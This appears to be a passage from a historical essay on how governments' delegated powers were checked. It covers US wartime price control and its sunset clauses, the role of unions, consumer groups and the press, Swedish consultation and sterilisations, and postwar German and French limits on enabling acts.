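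Congress addressed several of these complaints when it renewed the act in 1944, as the annotated text in the Office of Price Administration's *Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 and Stabilization Act of 1942* (1944) shows. Sellers could now protest at any time. They could ask for a review board to consider a protest before the administrator denied it, and if he took too long, the emergency court could set him a deadline. Dealers whom the agency barred from handling rationed goods could ask a federal district court to overturn the order, and had at least five days before it took effect. Congress also reduced the penalties for honest mistakes.

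The most important new right let criminal defendants ask the trial judge for permission to challenge the rule they were accused of breaking in the emergency court. The judge had to grant permission if the objection was made in good faith and the defendant had a reasonable excuse for not protesting earlier. The judge then paused the criminal case, and had to dismiss the charge if the emergency court struck down the rule.

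Ralph Counselman, who had pleaded guilty to overcharging for veal in the same winter as Yakus's sales, used this route to argue that the ceiling had forced him to operate at a loss. The emergency court ruled against him in April 1947 because he had shown his costs only for the first months of the year, when live calves were normally expensive. Giving him the hearing that Yakus had missed did not undo price control, which supports Rutledge's view that the harsher rule had been unnecessary, although Congress still did not let the trial judge decide the question.

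Roosevelt feared that the amendments would make it "somewhat harder to hold the line" on prices, but he signed them on 30 June, the day the Act was due to expire. A veto would have risked ending price control altogether. The deadline therefore gave Congress power to change the agency as well as end it.

A deadline that lets Congress repair an unfair procedure also lets lobbies seek favors. In the same renewal, Congress raised the minimum ceiling for fish from the average 1941 price to the average 1942 price, and helped retailers by removing a limit on the most expensive line of goods they could sell.

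### The summer without price control

In June 1946 Congress passed a renewal that would have weakened the controls so much that Truman vetoed it, and the existing Act expired on 30 June. In less than a month, food prices rose by 14 per cent and the overall cost of living by 6 per cent, according to Nuremberg Media's *US Congress Reinstates Office of Price Administration* (2021). Some of that rise probably came from sellers charging openly what they had already been charging on the black market. Public anger led Congress to pass a new Act, under which controls resumed on 25 July and a separate board was set up to help decide when they should end.

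This episode is the best evidence that the expiry date mattered. Under a permanent law, Truman could have vetoed the weaker version and kept his existing powers. Because the law was expiring, his veto left him without any of them for 25 days. The hard deadline also did harm, because prices jumped when Congress and the president could not agree in time.

Some landlords used the lapse in price control to win eviction orders in state courts. The new Act let the OPA block those orders, and the Supreme Court upheld this in April 1947. Letting a government's powers lapse therefore doesn't always stop it from later undoing what people did in the meantime.

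Meat shortages in the autumn turned voters against price control, and the Republicans won both houses of Congress in November. Truman lifted most remaining controls that month, keeping those on rents, sugar and rice. The OPA closed on 31 May 1947, with 619 employees left to finish its affairs. Voters did much to end price control. The deadline probably mattered less, since Truman acted months before it arrived.

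### Congress gives itself staff

The sunset clause forced Congress to review the OPA regularly, but Congress still needed people who understood what they were reviewing. The Legislative Reorganization Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, less than two months after the Administrative Procedure Act, addressed this need. It cut the number of standing committees from 33 to 15 in the Senate and from 48 to 19 in the House, so that each covered a clearer area. It let most of them hire up to four professional staff and expanded the research service in the Library of Congress. It also required the committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies carrying out the laws in their area.

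The Smith committee had been a temporary body for one set of investigations, led by a man who disliked much of what he was investigating. The new law gave the job permanently to committees that also wrote the statutes. Four staff members could hardly keep up with a large department, so the gain was modest, but it raised Congress's capacity just after the executive branch's had grown.

### Does the ratchet always hold?

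The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises work on government like a ratchet. In his account, a war or depression brings new powers, and some of them lapse when it ends. But the government stays larger than it would have been without the crisis, partly because people have grown used to it doing more.

The OPA fits the first half of his argument better than the second. Its general price ceilings ended in 1946, and almost all consumer rationing had ended by June 1947. The agency lost most of its staff and its powers over most of the economy.

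Rent control survived the end of general price control. The agency transferred about 6,000 employees to the Housing Expediter, another federal office, and federal rent control continued in some areas into the 1950s. New York took over its own controls, which still cover some apartments. Tenants were numerous and already had controlled rents to lose, while the industries that suffered most from price ceilings were well organised to oppose the ceilings.

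The clearest example of a wartime measure that lasted is income tax withholding. In 1943 Congress required employers to deduct income tax from each paycheck and send it to the Treasury, which made it practical to tax millions of people who had never paid income tax before. Unlike price control, withholding had no general expiry date, and it remains in place. This contrast suggests that sunset clauses work, but price control was also much more unpopular, and Congress may have set expiry dates on the powers it already wanted to end.

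The Emergency Court of Appeals was supposed to end with the original Act in June 1943, but Congress kept renewing it and gave it new cases under the rent laws and the Defense Production Act of 1950, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Emergency Court of Appeals, 1942-1962*. It closed in April 1962, nearly 15 years after the agency it had been created to check was abolished.

The court's design lasted longer still. When Congress wanted a court to hear disputes over the price controls of the early 1970s, it created the Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals on the same model. Rutledge's prediction about progeny was partly right, although Congress had already softened the feature he most objected to. The precedent made price controls easier to bring back, but the 1970s controls also ended, which counts against the strongest version of Higgs's claim.

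## Unions, consumer groups and the press as counterweights

Very few of the packers, farmers and shoppers who turned against price control filed a case in the Emergency Court of Appeals. They worked through trade associations, newspapers and elections instead. Organised groups and newspapers can't reverse an official decision themselves, but they can take what they find out to people who can.

If a food agency closes a kitchen because an inspector's thermometer is faulty, the owner loses a week's takings, which is not enough to justify hiring a lawyer and a bacteriologist. A restaurant association with 5,000 members can afford both. It can sue, publish a count of wrongful closures, or offer its members' cooperation in return for better thermometers. Before the next election, it can also tell members how their representative voted. Officials who expect these responses will take more care over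 the next closure.

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why people who need a group don't always form one. If a rule makes 100 million people each pay an extra dollar a year for bread, and the money goes to ten large bakeries, each bakery gains $10 million a year and will gladly pay for a lobbyist. A shopper would save only a dollar a year if the rule were repealed, whether or not she joined the campaign against it, so she probably won't join. Consumers and workers have still organised at times, and in some of the most important cases the state helped them.

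### The campaign for pure food

Government chemists had been documenting fake and contaminated food since the 1860s. Swann (2006) reports in *How Chemists Pushed for Consumer Protection* that members of Congress introduced about a hundred bills on the subject over a quarter of a century. But the evidence wasn't enough to get a general law passed without Harvey Wiley's coalition of women's clubs, doctors and state food officials.

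The women's clubs had largely solved Olson's problem before the campaign began. Their members already met for other reasons, so taking up one more cause took little extra effort. The National Consumers League, founded in 1899 to improve conditions in the clothing trade, joined the food campaign after the clubs supported its work on labour. By 1907 it had 63 local leagues in 22 states.

Journalists then made the subject urgent. From October 1905, Samuel Hopkins Adams described in *Collier's* magazine how sellers of patent medicines deceived, addicted and sometimes killed their customers. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) exposed conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants. Sinclair, a socialist, wanted readers to care about the workers, but they cared more about the meat. Theodore Roosevelt sent investigators, who confirmed the conditions in the book, and on 30 June 1906 he signed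 the Pure Food and Drug Act and the Meat Inspection Act.

Some companies wanted the laws too. Heinz, which sold ketchup and pickles nationally, assigned three employees to help get the food bill passed, because honest labels would hurt competitors who used cheap substitutes. The largest meatpackers opposed inspection until the scandal threatened their sales, then agreed to it on the condition that taxpayers would pay the inspectors (Lindsey 2026, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*).

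### Watching the new bureau

Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry had 28 inspectors in June 1907 and depended on help from state officials. The previous winter, James Tawney, a Minnesota congressman, had proposed an amendment that would have stopped the bureau from employing those officials. The Consumers League allied with the People's Lobby, a reform group in Washington, and took the story to the newspapers. The league warned that replacing the state officials would raise the cost of enforcement from $650,000 to $5 million a year, and the amendment failed.

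The same network helped when Wiley's rivals tried to force him out in 1911. A House committee investigated, and its Republicans joined the Democrats in clearing him, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Wiley Is Given a Clean Bill*. He left the next year anyway, worn down by the disputes. *Harvey W. Wiley*, a biography by the Food and Drug Administration, which succeeded his bureau, quotes the headline "Women weep as watchdog of the kitchen quits after 29 years".

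Food companies challenged the bureau when they thought it went too far. Wiley wanted to keep benzoate of soda, a common preservative, out of food. Manufacturers who used it demanded a hearing, and in 1908 Roosevelt, who had also quarrelled with Wiley over saccharin, appointed a board of outside chemists to review Wiley's decisions. The board found small amounts of benzoate harmless, and American regulators still allow it. Wiley's supporters in the press called the chemists agents of "food dopers", but the manufacturers appear to have been right. Consumer groups probably would not have raised the objection, because they feared that the bureau would do too little.

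Accounts differ on how much this scrutiny achieved. Swann, the FDA's historian, points to more than 31,000 published notices of action under the 1906 Act, or nearly a thousand a year until Congress replaced it in 1938. Toulin (2019) argues in *Old Methods Not Up to New Ways* that the Act was not a turning point, and that food companies quickly adopted the reformers' language and sold "purity" as a brand. Both accounts can be true because the penalties were so small. Fines were often not much more than $50, and one of Wiley's successors complained that some firms treated them as a licence fee.

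The reformers also struggled to close gaps in the law. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act didn't cover false claims that a medicine could cure a disease. Congress banned such claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove deliberate fraud, so a useless diabetes remedy stayed on sale even after officials showed in court that patients who relied on it were dying.

The law changed fundamentally only after another disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The government could charge the company only with misbranding, for calling the product an elixir when it contained no alcohol. The 1938 Act made companies submit new drugs for review before selling them. The National Consumers League reports in *NCL's Legacy of Activism* that it worked for that law too, and for stricter meat inspection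 in 1967. A lasting organisation can use a scandal to press for reform, but the 32 years between the two food and drug laws suggest that it can't easily win major changes without one.

### How the Wagner Act built unions

Factory workers had more at stake than shoppers, but an employer could fire anyone who tried to organise them. The National Labor Relations Act of July 1935, known as the Wagner Act, prohibited such firings. Congress wanted to strengthen workers' bargaining power and reduce strikes, but it also created a large, independent political force.

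The National Labor Relations Act bars employers from dismissing workers for joining a union, interfering with their organising or setting up unions they control. *Union Membership Trends in the United States* (Mayer, 2004) describes how workers can gain union representation. If most of them want a union, the employer can simply recognise it. If the employer refuses, the workers can ask the National Labor Relations Board for a secret ballot, as long as at least 30 per cent of them want one. A union that wins represents all the workers, including those who voted against it, and the employer must bargain with it but doesn't have to accept its terms.

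Under the National Labor Relations Act, if an employer fires a union organiser, the board can order him to take her back and pay her lost wages. The board must ask a federal appeals court to enforce the order, and the judges review it much as in *Crowell*. The Act gave workers rights against their employers, and the state paid to enforce them. In the terms of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this lowered the start-up cost of organising.

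Union membership then rose sharply. The shares below come from the Economic Policy Institute's *U.S. private-sector union membership rate, 1929–2019*, and the member counts come from Public Purpose's *US Private Sector Trade Union Membership*, whose percentages match the institute's.

| Year | Private-sector union members | Share of private-sector employees |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 3.5 million | 13.3% |
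| 1935 | 3.3 million | 14.2% |
| 1940 | 6.8 million | 24.3% |
| 1945 | 11.7 million | 33.9% |
| 1953 | 15.5 million | 35.7% |

The Act was only one cause. The share was still only 15 per cent in 1936, when many employers ignored the law because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down. It reached 19.5 per cent in 1937, the year the Court upheld the Act, but workers who occupied General Motors plants had won recognition two months before that ruling. The government helped unions again during the war. Unions promised not to strike, and in return the National War Labor Board often required union members who did not resign within 15 days to stay in the union until their contract ended.

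Farber, Herbst and colleagues found in *Unions and Inequality Over the Twentieth Century* that unions explain a significant share of the fall in income inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. They used the 1935 legalisation and the wartime board's policies to separate the effect of unions from other changes.

It's harder to show that unions restrained the government, since they supported it for most of this period. The best example is from May 1946, when Truman asked Congress for power to draft strikers into the army during a national rail strike. The House agreed within hours, by 306 votes to 13. Unions that had helped elect Truman turned against him, and a few days later the Senate removed the draft clause by 70 votes to 13. Union pressure was not the only reason, because the strike had ended while Truman was still speaking and the conservative Republican Robert Taft also opposed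 the draft. Still, the unions had the members and money to punish a friendly president politically for an abuse of power, which they would not have had in 1932.

A group that gains its strength from one statute can lose some of it through another. In 1947 Congress overrode Truman's veto to pass the Taft-Hartley Act, which limited strikes and boycotts and let states ban contracts that required workers to join a union. Mayer reports that only 7.2 per cent of private-sector employees were union members by 2003. Much of the decline in membership had other causes, such as the loss of factory jobs.

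### Sweden's two bargains

Swedish unions and employers put pressure on the government and eventually helped run its policies. In 1933 nearly a quarter of union members were out of work, and the Social Democrats governed without a majority in parliament. They wanted public works that paid normal wages, while the Farmers' League wanted higher prices for butter and other farm goods, which would make workers' food more expensive. In May the two parties agreed to vote for each other's programmes, a deal critics called a "cow trade", the Swedish expression for horse-trading.

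The crisis agreement gave the government much more control over the economy, but the government had to share that control from the first day. It had to consider farmers when expanding the public works and workers when raising food prices. Parliament also strengthened the unions in 1934 by agreeing to subsidise the unemployment insurance funds they ran, which gave workers a practical reason to join a union.

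Strikes and lockouts were the remaining problem. Sweden had lost more working days to them in the 1920s than almost any other country, and in 1931 soldiers shot five people dead at a demonstration against strike-breakers in Ådalen, northern Sweden. The government considered regulating industrial conflict by law. The main union confederation and the employers' confederation disliked each other, but they wanted even more to avoid legislation, so they began talks in 1936.

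In December 1938 Swedish unions and employers signed an agreement at Saltsjöbaden, a resort near Stockholm. Both sides promised to negotiate before any strike or lockout and to limit strikes and boycotts that hurt outsiders. Employers also agreed to give notice and consult before dismissing workers. A joint board, with equal numbers from each side, would handle disputes, including those that threatened essential services. The state already had a labour court, with judges nominated partly by the two sides. The agreement gave politicians little reason to take further powers over strikes, whereas most checks limit powers the government already has.

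After the war, union and employer nominees sat on the board of the agency that ran job centres and retraining, and on many other public boards. This let them see what officials were doing, but they also shared responsibility for it, which made it awkward to complain. In 1991 the employers decided to withdraw from most of these boards because they had concluded that their presence mainly lent authority to decisions they couldn't change.

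### Asking before the law exists

Sweden also consults affected groups before parliament votes on a proposal, through a referral system called *remiss*. The government usually begins by appointing a commission of inquiry, which may include members of several parties and experts from unions and employers. The commission publishes a report, and a ministry sends it to the agencies, local councils, courts and private organisations that the proposal would affect, normally giving them about three months to reply in writing. Agencies under the government have to reply, but private bodies can choose whether to, and anyone can comment without being invited.

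The replies are public documents. When ministers send a bill to parliament, they summarise the comments and explain why they accepted or rejected the main ones, so members can see who objected. The 1974 constitution requires the government to obtain the opinions it needs from the relevant public authorities, and to give organisations and individuals a chance to comment where necessary.

Sweden consults on a new power before granting it, whereas American notice and comment begins after Congress has granted the power. If Sweden proposed letting a food agency close kitchens without a hearing, restaurant owners and judges could object before the proposal became law. But ministers can reject every objection as long as they give reasons, and a government in a hurry can shorten the deadline for comments. The system also works only for people who have someone to write on their behalf.

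### Capture

The groups best able to watch a regulator are often the companies it regulates, and they may end up steering it. Political scientists call this capture. A classic example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Huntington complained had come to depend on the railroads. The food laws of 1906 are an earlier example.

Distillers of straight whiskey, made from aged grain spirit, competed with producers who mixed neutral alcohol with flavouring and colour. Wiley sided with the distillers, and in 1907 the government ruled that many of the mixtures could be called whiskey only with a qualifier such as "imitation". The evidence suggests that the distillers were mainly trying to hurt competitors, according to *Straight Whiskey and Dirty Politics*, an Econlib article in which a co-author summarises a paper from the journal *Public Choice*. The rival producers appealed to President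 Taft, who in December 1909 let them use the name as long as the label disclosed what was in the bottle.

Heinz had a similar interest in benzoate, because it had learned to make ketchup without the preservative while many cheaper brands still relied on it. The company paid press agents to write favourably about Wiley, and he used his connection with Heinz to bypass the Secretary of Agriculture and reach the president. His wide support protected him from dismissal, but one of his allies was a rich company that profited from his decisions.

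Lindsey makes a stronger charge, that federal meat inspection gave large packers a mark of quality at public expense while smaller plants faced new costs to meet the standard. This is plausible, and the packers did bargain for public funding. But a firm can benefit from a law without having controlled it, and shoppers wanted cleaner meat as well.

Competitors corrected both the whiskey ruling and the benzoate ban within a few years. Sweden seeks the same benefit deliberately by giving opposing interests seats on the same board. Unions and employers can prevent each other from capturing an agency, but neither has much reason to defend a third party.

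### Farm and domestic workers

The Wagner Act's definition of an employee excluded anyone working "as an agricultural laborer, or in the domestic service of any family". The wording appears in the 1935 text in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *The National Labor Relations Act* and remains in the government's current version, govinfo's *National Labor Relations Act* (2025). Congress also excluded these workers from the federal old-age pensions it created in 1935 and the minimum wage of 1938.

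The pension law excluded the jobs held by about two thirds of black workers. Southern Democrats, who chaired many important committees, represented planters who depended on cheap black labour. Historians disagree about how much that explains the exclusion. Officials also doubted that they could collect contributions from millions of small farms and private households, and the exclusion affected more white workers than black workers.

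Black Americans had some organised representation. Charles Houston, a lawyer for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, told senators in 1935 that the pension bill resembled a sieve with holes just the right size to lose most black workers. His warning had little effect because most black Southerners could not vote, so their representatives could ignore it without risking their seats.

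Congress corrected the exclusions one law at a time. It extended pensions to regularly employed farm and domestic workers in 1950 and to more of them in 1954. It extended the federal minimum wage to many farm workers in 1966, soon after the civil rights laws, and to domestic workers in 1974. Federal law still gives neither group a right to bargain collectively. Mayer reports that nine states had granted farm workers that right by 2002. California's 1975 law followed years of strikes and a national boycott of grapes led by Cesar Chavez's union. The union could urge shoppers to avoid stores that sold the grapes, partly because the Taft-Hartley limits on such boycotts did not apply to workers outside the Act.

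### Sweden's sterilisations

The most serious failure happened in Sweden, the country with the most consultation. A law that took effect in 1935 let the authorities sterilise people without their consent if officials judged them mentally incapable of giving it. In 1941 parliament widened the grounds to include an "asocial" way of life. The new law formally required consent from anyone capable of giving it, but officials often made the operation a condition of leaving an institution or having an abortion.

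The official inquiry counted about 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975, more than nine in ten of them on women. Many women wanted the operation, sometimes because another pregnancy would have endangered them, but the inquiry estimated that more than 20,000 people were forced or pressured into it.

The policy met little opposition in Sweden because the organised groups broadly agreed with it. Politicians from the main parties supported the laws, and the doctors and administrators whom ministers consulted were often the people who would apply them. Patients in asylums and girls in reform schools had no association to speak for them in these consultations. Sweden had had a parliamentary ombudsman since 1809, but the office was of limited use against abuses that the law permitted.

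From 1976, a new Swedish law required a person's own consent to sterilisation, 41 years after the first sterilisation law took effect, but victims still received nothing. Historians described the programme in a book in 1991, which got little notice outside universities. In August 1997 the journalist Maciej Zaremba wrote about it in *Dagens Nyheter*, one of the country's largest newspapers, and the foreign press took up the story. The government appointed its inquiry within weeks, and in 1999, 64 years after the first law took effect, parliament agreed to pay each surviving victim 175,000 kronor.

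## Limits on delegated power in postwar West Germany and France

West Germany and France set up outside bodies that could overrule parliament, because earlier German and French parliaments had given their power away. In March 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, and in July 1940 the French parliament gave Marshal Philippe Pétain the power to write a new constitution. Each used an **enabling act**, a law by which a parliament hands general lawmaking power to the executive.

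Lindseth (2004), in *The Paradox of Parliamentary Supremacy*, argues that both votes grew out of a legal belief shared by politicians and lawyers in the two countries: parliament spoke for the people and could therefore do anything, including give away its own power. If he is right, protecting a parliament requires limiting its power. Lindseth contrasts his account with that of Carl Schmitt, a leading legal theorist of the early Nazi regime, who wrote in 1936 that modern economies changed too fast for parliaments and that lawmaking would inevitably pass to the executive. Schmitt welcomed this change, which was much like the one Hayek feared.

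### The German enabling acts

Germany's habit of delegating lawmaking power to the government began in the First World War. In August 1914 the German parliament, the Reichstag, let the government take whatever economic measures the war required. In April 1919 the assembly of the new Weimar Republic passed an act giving ministers similar powers for the return to peace, in consultation with a 28-member committee. Ministers used the act to make 92 major laws, including much of the early German welfare state.

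In October 1923, when prices were doubling every few days, the Reichstag passed an act that let Gustav Stresemann's coalition override even constitutional rights. The act was to lapse if the coalition broke up, which it did within weeks. By then ministers had issued 36 major laws and created a new currency that helped end the inflation.

The next chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, received similar powers that December. Inflation had made old debts almost worthless, and Germany's highest court had ruled that creditors could sue for the debts' real value. Marx's government still capped repayment at 15 per cent of the original sum. According to Lindseth, the judges could not overturn the cap because it rested on an enabling act passed with a majority large enough to amend the constitution.

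Most lawyers, on the left and the right, accepted that parliament could let ministers make rules. Under the prevailing German theory, anything in the form of a statute counted as legislation. A parliament that passed a statute telling a minister to make the rules had therefore legislated, and it did not have to settle any question itself. In the early 1920s Heinrich Triepel and Fritz Poetzsch objected that the constitution had given lawmaking to the people's elected representatives, who had no right to pass it on, but few agreed with them.

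Historians usually put more blame on Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, which let the president issue emergency decrees. After 1930 no coalition could command a majority, and Chancellor Heinrich Brüning governed through these decrees. He still submitted them to the Reichstag, which could annul them, but the Social Democrats chose not to vote for annulment. Franz von Papen, who replaced him in 1932, stopped seeking parliamentary support. President Paul von Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933, and a decree under Article 48 suspended civil liberties a month later.

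Hitler then went back to the older method. On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag passed his Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, which let the cabinet make laws that contradicted the constitution. The act's title, which referred to relieving "the distress of the people and the Reich", took its wording from Marx's act of 1923. Like Stresemann's act, it would end if another government took office, and it was also due to expire on 1 April 1937. But the Reichstag, which by then contained no opposition, renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943. The American price control act, by contrast, expired on time because Congress was still free to refuse a renewal.

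A better rule about delegation would hardly have changed the vote on the 1933 Enabling Act. The Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist members, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber. Lindseth accepts that delegation gave the Nazis the legal means to take over but did not necessarily cause the takeover. His stronger point is that judges and civil servants had seen enabling acts for almost twenty years, so this one looked lawful to them and they went on working. A dictator needs many officials, and some of them might have hesitated if the act had been plainly illegal.

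### France's full powers

The French parliament was more reluctant. It granted its government general decree powers only in February 1918, more than three years into the war, and let them lapse afterwards. When Raymond Poincaré asked for such powers in 1924 to deal with the country's finances, Édouard Herriot, the leader of the Radical party, accused him of returning to "imperial methods", meaning those of the Napoleons. In July 1926 the socialist Léon Blum told members that they represented national sovereignty but did not own it, so they couldn't give it away.

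Neither man kept up his opposition for long. Within weeks of Blum's speech, Herriot had joined a new Poincaré government that asked for decree powers and got them. Blum asked for them as prime minister in 1937 and again in 1938. He said that such requests had by then become mainly a question of whether parliament trusted the government. Parliament did not trust his government, and he resigned both times.

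The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, ruled in 1907 that it could review decrees made under delegated powers. But it would not consider whether parliament should have delegated those powers, and it usually interpreted the delegations broadly. In 1931 the jurist Raymond Carré de Malberg warned that only political expediency limited which powers parliament could delegate, and that it could delegate even the power to change the constitution. On 10 July 1940, with the German army occupying most of the country, members of parliament voted 569 to 80 to give Pétain full powers and let him draft a new constitution.

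The defeat surely explains more of that vote than legal theory does. Lindseth replies that the vote was legal because of the doctrine, which had been in place since the 1870s, and not because of the occupation.

American courts, by contrast, had struck down two New Deal delegations of power in 1935, including the one that authorized the poultry code. They have rarely struck one down since, but Congress has known that they could.

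### The West German repair

The politicians who met in Bonn in 1948 to write West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, wanted to avoid the mistakes of Weimar. Some of their changes made the government more secure. The Bundestag, the new lower house, could remove a chancellor only by electing another at the same time, so parties that agreed on nothing else could no longer combine to bring one down. The president lost his emergency powers.

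The Basic Law also limited parliament. Weimar's constitution had listed rights at the end, and many lawyers read them as aspirations. The Basic Law puts them first, and Article 1 makes them binding on "the legislature, the executive and the judiciary", in the English text published by the World Intellectual Property Organization. Under Article 79, no majority can abolish human dignity, democracy or the separation of powers, even by amending the constitution.

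Article 80 lets parliament allow ministers to issue regulations, but the authorizing statute must state the content, purpose and extent of the power. The idea came partly from Triepel and Poetzsch and partly from US occupation officials, who had brought American limits on delegation into the Bavarian constitution, which served as a model in Bonn.

Article 19(4) of the Basic Law gives anyone whose rights a public authority violates the right to go to court. It was a response to Nazi rule, under which a Prussian law of 1936 barred administrative courts from reviewing the Gestapo's orders. West Germany rebuilt those courts, and a code of 1960 gave them common procedures.

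Suppose a West German food office orders a restaurant to close. The owner files an objection, which normally suspends the order while the case is pending. If officials think the danger is too great to wait, they can enforce the order at once, and the owner can ask a judge to restore the suspension. At the trial the judge establishes the facts himself, whereas an American judge would usually accept the agency's findings, as in *Crowell*. The German owner therefore gets a fuller review, and the state has to pay for many more judges.

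The right to a court has an exception. In 1968 parliament amended Article 10 so that, when the state secretly intercepts letters or calls to protect its security, a law can keep the target from being told and replace court review with review by a body that the legislature appoints. The Constitutional Court accepted this in 1970, over three dissents.

### A delegation the Court refused and one it allowed

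The Federal Constitutional Court opened in 1951, and anyone who had exhausted the other courts could complain to it that a right had been violated. It applied Article 80 almost immediately. The occupying armies had divided Baden and Württemberg into three states, and the federal parliament passed a law to merge them. One clause let the interior minister issue any regulations "necessary for the execution" of that law. The state of Baden opposed the merger and sued.

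The Court struck the clause down because nobody reading it could foresee when the minister would use his power or what he would do with it. The judges said that parliament could not escape its lawmaking duties by delegating them without setting limits. The government lost little beyond a convenient shortcut, since the merger itself survived. Voters approved the merger that December, and Baden-Württemberg came into existence in 1952.

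The Price Act of April 1948 was a harder test because it granted a much larger power. This temporary measure from the occupation let officials fix prices, rents and fees for all goods and services, but not wages, and issue orders to maintain the price level. Read literally, it allowed roughly what Hayek had warned about.

In November 1958 the Court upheld the act by reading it narrowly. Officials could use it only to prevent serious disturbances of the general price level, not to redesign the economy. Lindseth adds that the judges gave weight to the Bundestag's right to veto regulations, as a counterbalance to the wide grant of power. The Court often upholds statutes in this way, by choosing a reading that the constitution permits.

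A critic could fairly say that the judges had written the limits that Article 80 required parliament to write. Those limits still constrained officials, and a seller could challenge an order in court by arguing that it had nothing to do with the general price level. But Article 80 does not make delegated powers expire. In 1951 parliament had extended the "temporary" 1948 act until a new price law replaced it. No new law ever came, and the act is still in force.

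From the late 1950s, the Court went beyond Article 80. It held that parliament must decide the most important questions itself, especially those that affect basic rights, and cannot delegate them even with precise instructions. The line is hard to draw. In a 1981 case, the judges let a state leave the rules on repeating a school year largely to its education ministry, but required the legislature to decide when a school could expel a pupil, because expulsion does far more damage.

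This rule determines who decides, but it does not ensure a good decision. In 2003 the Court held that a school authority could not refuse to employ a Muslim teacher for wearing a headscarf when no statute allowed it. Several states then passed statutes banning headscarves for teachers. The affected women had gained a public debate and a legislative vote, but many still could not teach.

Article 80 still has some force. In 2016, according to a summary in the German criminal-law journal HRR-Strafrecht, the Constitutional Court struck down a clause in a law that made it a crime to break European rules on beef labelling. Parliament had let a ministry list which breaches counted. The Court held that people must be able to tell from the statute itself what they can be imprisoned for, and it repeated that a delegation must be more precise the more heavily it affects people. This is a stricter test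 than American courts applied in 1944 to Albert Yakus, who went to prison over a beef regulation.

### France bans delegation and carries on

Article 13 of France's constitution of October 1946 appeared to forbid delegation altogether, since it gave the National Assembly alone the right to make laws and barred it from delegating that right. But the drafters had deliberately left the meaning of "law" vague, and governments soon took advantage of the vagueness.

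In August 1948 the French parliament passed an act declaring that a long list of subjects were "by their nature" not matters for legislation. The list included price controls, energy use, the running of nationalised companies and the staffing of public services. Ministers could therefore regulate these subjects by decree, and even rewrite existing statutes, without parliament formally delegating any power. By 1954 they had issued about 350 such decrees.

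The ban was too strict to govern under, so everybody looked for a way around it. In February 1953 the Conseil d'État offered a more workable rule in an advisory opinion. Parliament could delegate, but it had to set the essential rules itself on matters such as civil liberties, and it could not make a grant so general and vague that it gave up national sovereignty. German judges were working out a similar rule at the same time. But the Conseil d'État could not strike down a statute, so parliament was free to ignore the advice. That July parliament gave Joseph Laniel's government wide economic powers.

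### De Gaulle's constitution

In May 1958 an uprising by settlers and soldiers in Algeria, then under French rule, brought down the Fourth Republic. Parliament turned to Charles de Gaulle and let his government draft a new constitution. The vote closely resembled that of 1940, but this time members attached conditions. The constitution had to preserve elections by universal suffrage, the separation of powers, independent courts and a government answerable to parliament. De Gaulle also had to consult a committee made up mostly of members of parliament and then win a referendum, which he did in September with about four fifths of the vote.

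France's 1958 constitution gave the executive far more power to make rules. Article 34 lists the subjects on which parliament legislates, including civil liberties, crimes and taxes. Article 37 leaves everything else to the government, which can regulate it by decree without parliament's approval. Article 38 lets parliament authorise the government, for a limited period, to issue ordinances on parliament's subjects. The constitution also created the Conseil constitutionnel, or Constitutional Council, mainly to stop parliament from legislating on subjects left to the government.

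In practice the change was smaller than the drafters intended. Lindseth reports that the courts still let parliament legislate on nearly any subject and left mostly secondary details to the government. Some lawyers thought that decrees under Article 37 were now beyond review because they no longer rested on a statute. The Conseil d'État rejected this view in June 1959, holding that even these decrees had to respect the general principles of law.

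In April 1962, French voters approved a law that let de Gaulle take any measures needed to carry out the peace agreement with Algeria. He used it to create a special military court for members of the OAS, an underground group that was killing people to keep Algeria French. No one could appeal against the court's verdicts. It sentenced one of the group's organisers, André Canal, to death, and he asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the ordinance that had set it up.

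On 19 October, with Canal's execution imminent, the Conseil d'État annulled the ordinance. It reasoned that the voters had allowed de Gaulle to use his regulatory power more widely than usual but had not given him legislative power. His measures were therefore still open to review, and the emergency did not justify such a serious breach of a defendant's rights, particularly the ban on appeals. De Gaulle was furious and ordered a review of the Conseil d'État itself, but the resulting reforms were modest. In January 1963 parliament gave his ordinances the force of law after the fact. De Gaulle also commuted Canal's sentence.

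The judges placed fewer limits on Article 16, under which the president can take all necessary measures in a grave crisis. De Gaulle invoked it in April 1961, when four generals tried to seize power in Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. In March 1962 the Conseil d'État ruled that it could not review his decision to invoke the article, or the measures he took under it on subjects that normally belong to parliament.

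The Conseil constitutionnel began protecting individual rights in 1971. The police authorities in Paris had refused to register an association that supported a Maoist newspaper, and a court overruled them. The government then got a bill through the National Assembly that would have let officials delay a registration while judges examined the group's aims. The Senate opposed the bill, and its president referred it to the Conseil. In July the Conseil struck out the main provision as a violation of freedom of association, relying on a phrase in the preamble to the 1946 constitution that few people had thought enforceable.

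### Did the rules do the work?

The historian Charles Maier offers a different explanation for why Western Europe was so much steadier after 1945 than after 1918. He credits the inclusion of workers in the political order, through trade unions, interest groups and state economic agencies that bargained with them. In this account parliaments mattered less and less. Lindseth answers that the bargains still needed approval from bodies that people regarded as legitimate, and he notes that Maier later accepted that parliamentary representation was necessary. But Maier's concession doesn't show that Article 80 was necessary too.

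Low unemployment must have helped too. Unemployment in Germany reached about 30 per cent in 1932, whereas in West Germany it fell from about 11 per cent in 1950 to about 1 per cent in 1960. The two largest political groups won 82 per cent of the vote in 1957, so chancellors had stable majorities and little reason to ask for emergency powers. Voters also remembered what had happened the last time chancellors governed with such powers.

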